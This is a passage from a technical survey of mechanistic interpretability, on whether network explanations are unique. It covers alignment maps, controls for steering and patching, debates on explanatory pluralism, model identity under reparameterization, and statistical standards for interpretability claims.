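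Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so both circuits output 0. Changing B₁ to 0 in the first circuit changes the output to 1. In the second circuit, changing B₁ alone doesn't affect the output, because no other part reads it. The translated intervention produces the expected output only by changing D as well. The translation therefore combines an unread bit and the final answer into an intermediate step, much as the misleading direction combined an unread unit and a dormant one.

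No linear map can make this translation, because B₂ is not a weighted sum of B₁ and D plus a constant. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore rules out both this case and the construction in the theorem. The main justification for this restriction is that neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a plausible heuristic and know of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that requires a nonlinear map.

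That is weak evidence if researchers have mostly searched with linear maps. Nonlinear codes occur in smaller networks. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The proofs about outputs don't settle the matter either, because for language models they cover only the last hidden layer.

Linear maps don't fully solve the problem either. The misleading direction in the three-unit network is linear, and so are the DAS directions whose effects exceed those of the whole vector. Sutter and colleagues found that the interchange accuracy of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that these maps can learn part of the task too. The researchers lean towards linear maps because the maps' accuracy follows the model's training, but they say they can't justify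 this preference formally.

The alternative is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network doesn't perform. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, or measuring the length of its description, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. For alignment maps too, any fixed rule for trading accuracy against complexity would be an added preference, like choosing the network with the smallest weights. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

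Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging maps by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. This is a reason to reject the map in the theorem, which relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. Knowing that such a map exists doesn't help us predict how the network will respond to an input we haven't tried.

### Controls for learned interventions

To compare two steering vectors, researchers should scale them to the same length, include scores for unsteered text, and test the opposite of each vector. If v and −v lead to similar scores, it means little that another vector scores similarly to v. To look for a null space shared by many prompts, researchers can stack the Jacobians for those prompts into one matrix. A direction is in every prompt's null space only if the stacked matrix maps it to zero.

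To test whether a direction inside an MLP layer carries the variable, one can remove the part that the output matrix maps to zero and patch along what remains. If the direction does carry the variable, the patch's effect should change little. When Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction in GPT-2 this way, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a similar test of the residual-stream direction, it fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

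Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector alongside the effect of every learned patch. They patch the whole vector both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, in case the network combines information from two places. They also repeat the learned patch with all later attention weights held at their original values. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they swapped information between positive and negative versions of a film review. Patching a DAS direction at the verb in layer 10 had 86% of the effect of changing the whole input, compared with 9% for patching the whole vector there. With attention held fixed, the DAS effect also dropped to 9%, so the direction had worked mainly by changing how much later layers attended to the verb.

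For alignment maps, the simplest control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. High accuracy there means that the map can produce the result even when the network is untrained. Researchers should also test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Even if a map passes this test, other maps may pass too, so it is worth fitting the same kind of map to an algorithm with different intermediate steps. If both algorithms pass, interchange accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

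## Arguments over whether explanations must be unique

Two algorithms with different steps can both pass every test a researcher runs on a network. Some researchers conclude that the tests are too weak, because they think the network implements only one algorithm. Others accept both explanations if both are useful.

### One explanation to find

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and the internal structure that captures them is the reason for its answers. The paper calls the ideal description of this structure the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful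 if the values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, using the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that the success of scientific theories at predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. By the same reasoning, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that networks' representations probably correspond to real things, because networks predict new data so well. They also conclude that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it accurately predicts the activations at every layer, including under interventions.

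This gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately true, but not that only one explanation can succeed. In the XOR network with two hidden neurons, the output gate can be read as OR or XOR, and both readings predict every activation on every input. Both are perfectly faithful by the definition, and only an intervention can distinguish them. When conflicting explanations pass the same tests, at least one of them is false, so it takes no miracle for a false explanation to pass those tests.

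Ayonrinde and Jaburi think different purposes call for different descriptions. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input is perfectly faithful and proves that the input leads to the output, but it is too long to help anyone understand the network. A good explanation leaves out some details, and which ones it can leave out depends on its users. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system wants more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model. So even on their view, a network can have several correct explanations, as long as they describe the same structure at different levels of detail.

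### Several useful explanations

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has a single natural division into parts. Researchers often worry that features split into narrower ones in larger sparse autoencoders, but this is a problem only if there is one correct list of features. The paper suggests explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several overlapping models for different purposes. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms, and no level is the only real one. Researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

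A more radical view, proposed by Nanda and others in 2025, gives up explanation as the goal and instead judges methods by their results on measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal structures that would also succeed there but fail at the ultimate goal. They cite evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the data change.

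Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't help when explanations contradict each other about an experiment nobody has done yet. In the earlier network that adds three numbers, for example, someone who tests only the swap from (4, 5, 6) has no reason to drop either the x + y or the y + z hypothesis, although they predict different results for the swap from (4, 7, 5).

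### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues take a third position, that every claim should name the quantity it is about, the interventions involved, and the equivalence class of explanations consistent with the evidence. The class may contain many explanations, as long as their differences don't matter for the task. They suggest the following minimum requirements.

| Task | What the evidence should determine |
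|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | the representation, up to an invertible linear map and a shift |
| Steering | the subspace that holds the concept |
| Editing knowledge | the individual elements of the representation |

They also sort claims by the evidence each one requires, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As in the earlier example of refusals, a successful prediction establishes only an association, and an intervention establishes an effect on the tested prompts. Counterfactual claims require the strongest evidence, for example the claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered.

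Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only the relevant activations changed. Their view is more plausible for claims about concepts such as harmfulness, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would alter only that concept.

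### The objection that the weights are known

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all its activations, so it may seem irrelevant to explaining it that other networks would give the same outputs. Similarly, we can't learn how a spring-driven watch works from a battery-powered watch that shows the same time.

The usual reply is that a quantity can't by itself explain behaviour if the network can be rewritten to change that quantity while still computing the same function. In the two-neuron network, rescaling changes the first neuron's activation but not the output, so the activation explains the output only together with the outgoing weight. Kim reversed a ranking of attention heads without changing any prediction, so the ranking can't explain the predictions.

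*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) applies the same kind of test to measurements of hidden representations. It finds that a rewrite can change a statistic computed without labels, and that this change can affect classification decisions.

The reply is convincing for rescaling, reordering and rotation because these preserve the steps of the computation and change only the numbers that encode them. But it goes too far if it implies that only quantities determined by the function can explain behaviour, since then no internal mechanism could. A network that sorts a list and a network that counts duplicates can compute the same function, and a mechanistic explanation should distinguish them, just as it should distinguish a spring from a battery.

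The objection also addresses only part of the problem, because ignoring other networks doesn't remove the ambiguity. Exhaustive searches found many explanations for a single network even when all its weights were known.

The objection does hold for work on one particular model, which often requires its actual numbers:

- **Editing.** Setting the first neuron's incoming weight to 3 changes the output at x = 1 from 6 to 9 in the original network, but from 6 to 1.8 in the rescaled one.
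- **Pruning.** A tool that removes heads with small gradients acts on the weights it is given, and the resulting loss of accuracy is real even if a rewritten model would have lost less.
- **Monitoring.** An alarm that goes off when the first neuron's activation exceeds 5 responds to x above 2.5 in the original network and to x above 0.5 in the rescaled one.

An edit or alarm that works is no less useful because it depends on the coordinates, but engineers may have to adjust it whenever they rewrite the model. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) gives a condition under which an editing tool avoids this problem. Let F be the tool, θ the weights and g a symmetry. The condition is

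F(gθ) = gF(θ),

which means that editing the rewritten network gives a rewritten version of the edited network. The instruction "set the incoming weight to 3" fails this condition. "Multiply the incoming weight by 1.5" satisfies it for rescaling, and gives an output of 9 in both versions.

### Which model is "this model"

The objection assumes that we know which model we are talking about, but companies retrain, compress and rewrite models while keeping the same name. *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* (Glukhov, 2026) considers three ways to decide whether two trained models are the same.

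To decide whether two models are the same, one can compare their behaviour, but a finite number of tests can show only that they differ, not that they agree on every input. One can also compare their weights, but many different weights compute the same function. A third option is to rely on the training process, which requires a rule for when two training runs count as producing the same system.

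A checksum of the weights can verify that a file is an exact copy, but it differs between equivalent models such as the original and rescaled two-neuron networks. Glukhov asks anyone who identifies models by their structure to state which differences don't count, for example by giving a rule that picks one representative from each equivalence class. One such rule for rescaling is to balance each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which gave √6 in the two-neuron network. Deep ReLU networks have further symmetries, so this rule could still pick different representatives for equivalent networks.

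This matters for regulation because the EU AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". A compressed model may count as the same system when judged by its behaviour, within some tolerance, but as a different one when judged by its structure. Glukhov wants regulators to specify which criterion applies, and model registries to record why they treat a new version as an update instead of a replacement. Engineers also need to check whether earlier interpretability findings still apply to the new version. If they rotate a model's residual stream before compressing it, a monitor that uses a direction found earlier will fail unless they rotate the direction too.

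### Comparison with rival formulations of mechanics

Physicists use several formulations of classical mechanics without arguing over which is the true one. Consider a mass m on a spring with stiffness k, displaced by x. In Newton's formulation, the spring exerts a force of −kx, so the acceleration a satisfies

m·a = −k·x.

Lagrange's formulation starts from energies instead of forces. For every path the mass could take, it adds up the kinetic energy minus the potential energy over time. This difference is ½mv² − ½kx², where v is the velocity. The actual path is one for which small changes have no first-order effect on the total. This condition gives m·a = −k·x again.

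The two formulations also give the same results for interventions. If we make the spring four times as stiff, both predict that the mass will oscillate twice as fast. Both also leave some quantities undetermined, since adding 5 joules to the potential energy everywhere doesn't change the motion. Joshi and colleagues make a similar comparison with Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometric relations.

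Some explanations of networks are related in this way. For example, swapping "true" and "false" for a neuron and adjusting the gates to match leaves the predictions for every experiment unchanged. Other pairs are translations of each other only for some interventions. This is true of the earlier dictionaries for coloured shapes if the direction for each combined feature, such as "blue square", is the sum of the directions for its colour and shape. To turn a blue square red, we can switch "blue" off and "red" on, or switch "blue square" off and "red square" on, and both changes add the same vector. But if the colour and shape directions are linearly independent, no change to the combined features has the same effect as removing blue without adding another colour.

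The hypotheses that the adding network stores x + y and that it stores y + z predict different outputs for the same swap, so they are not translations of each other. They are more like the epicycle and gravity accounts of planetary motion. Enough epicycles (circles moving on circles) can reproduce a planet's past positions very closely, but only a theory of gravity predicts how the planet would move if a heavy object passed nearby.

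Two explanations are translations of each other if we can match every intervention in one with an intervention in the other that has the same predicted result. Choosing between them is then a matter of convenience. If they predict different results from the same physical change to the network, at most one is right, and an experiment can rule out the other.

Comparing outputs alone isn't enough to tell some explanations apart. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats an explanation as a translation into a model that a person can use. Among other conditions, it requires that translating an input and then applying the human model gives the same result as running the network and then translating its output. For the adding network, (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) both satisfy this condition, although their intermediate steps differ.

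The answer also depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva apply their criterion for equivalent interpretations only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. At one extreme, the interpretation is the whole circuit, and only that circuit implements it. At the other, it is a single step from input to output, which every network with that behaviour implements, so even sorting and counting are equivalent if they produce the same outputs.

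Sun and Toneva also tested their score for shared interpretations on language models that had to choose the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium used one circuit for this task, and Pythia models of all sizes used another. Consistent with those studies, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A description of the mechanism in one family may therefore not apply to the other, although both perform the same task.

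### Which assumptions papers state

Lin and Liu (May 2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether researchers state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing, and one person coded all ten.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
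|---|---|---|---|
| The main text states the assumptions that identify the claim (a full "yes" requires a separate section) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The paper includes a test that could show the claim to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| The paper distinguishes a good score from evidence that the explanation is the right one | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last distinction comes from two papers about how such methods fail. One is Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches.

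In a larger sample of 30 papers, two coders found no separate section on assumptions. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't reliably show whether a paper has such a section. They also often disagreed, with agreement of 0.26 on whether papers stated assumptions and 0.43 on how papers used scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their hand-picked sample of ten can't show how common the problem is in the field.

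Joshi and colleagues looked at the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for example when a paper called a set of components "the circuit" after showing only that changing them affected the output. The count covers possible misreadings, because researchers may conventionally use "encodes" and similar words in a weaker sense.

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy identifies it. The main text should list the assumptions, test each important one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the circuit that chooses the right name in GPT-2, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the difference in logits measures the behaviour of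 interest. Lin and Liu recognise that such lists could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check them for substance.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more formal standard. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, where some activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also draw on neuroscience and propose five principles for inferring mechanisms. They add that researchers need evidence from outside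 a model to establish what its mechanisms reveal about the world.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that need different solutions:

- The result varies by chance, for example between seeds or datasets.
- None of the explanations under consideration fits the network well.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another.

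The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Researchers specify which questions matter and how much, which explanations they will consider, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the score for the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from symmetries that the researchers accept in advance. They are free to choose different questions, but once they have fixed all three choices, the network determines which explanations are best. This leaves room for pluralism about goals without making every explanation equally good.

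In the earlier example with nodes A and B, only one explanation remained once the questions included what happens when researchers force a node to 1. The paper notes that when some explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations. Researchers can reduce that number by considering fewer explanations, but then uniqueness depends partly on which ones they choose to consider. If several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

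It also recommends repeating each analysis on networks or data that lack the structure in question, for example by randomising the weights or shuffling the labels. This can take little computation, because 20 comparisons are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. These comparisons help detect results like the salmon's, but they don't make an explanation unique, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all outperform the random versions. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for later tests.
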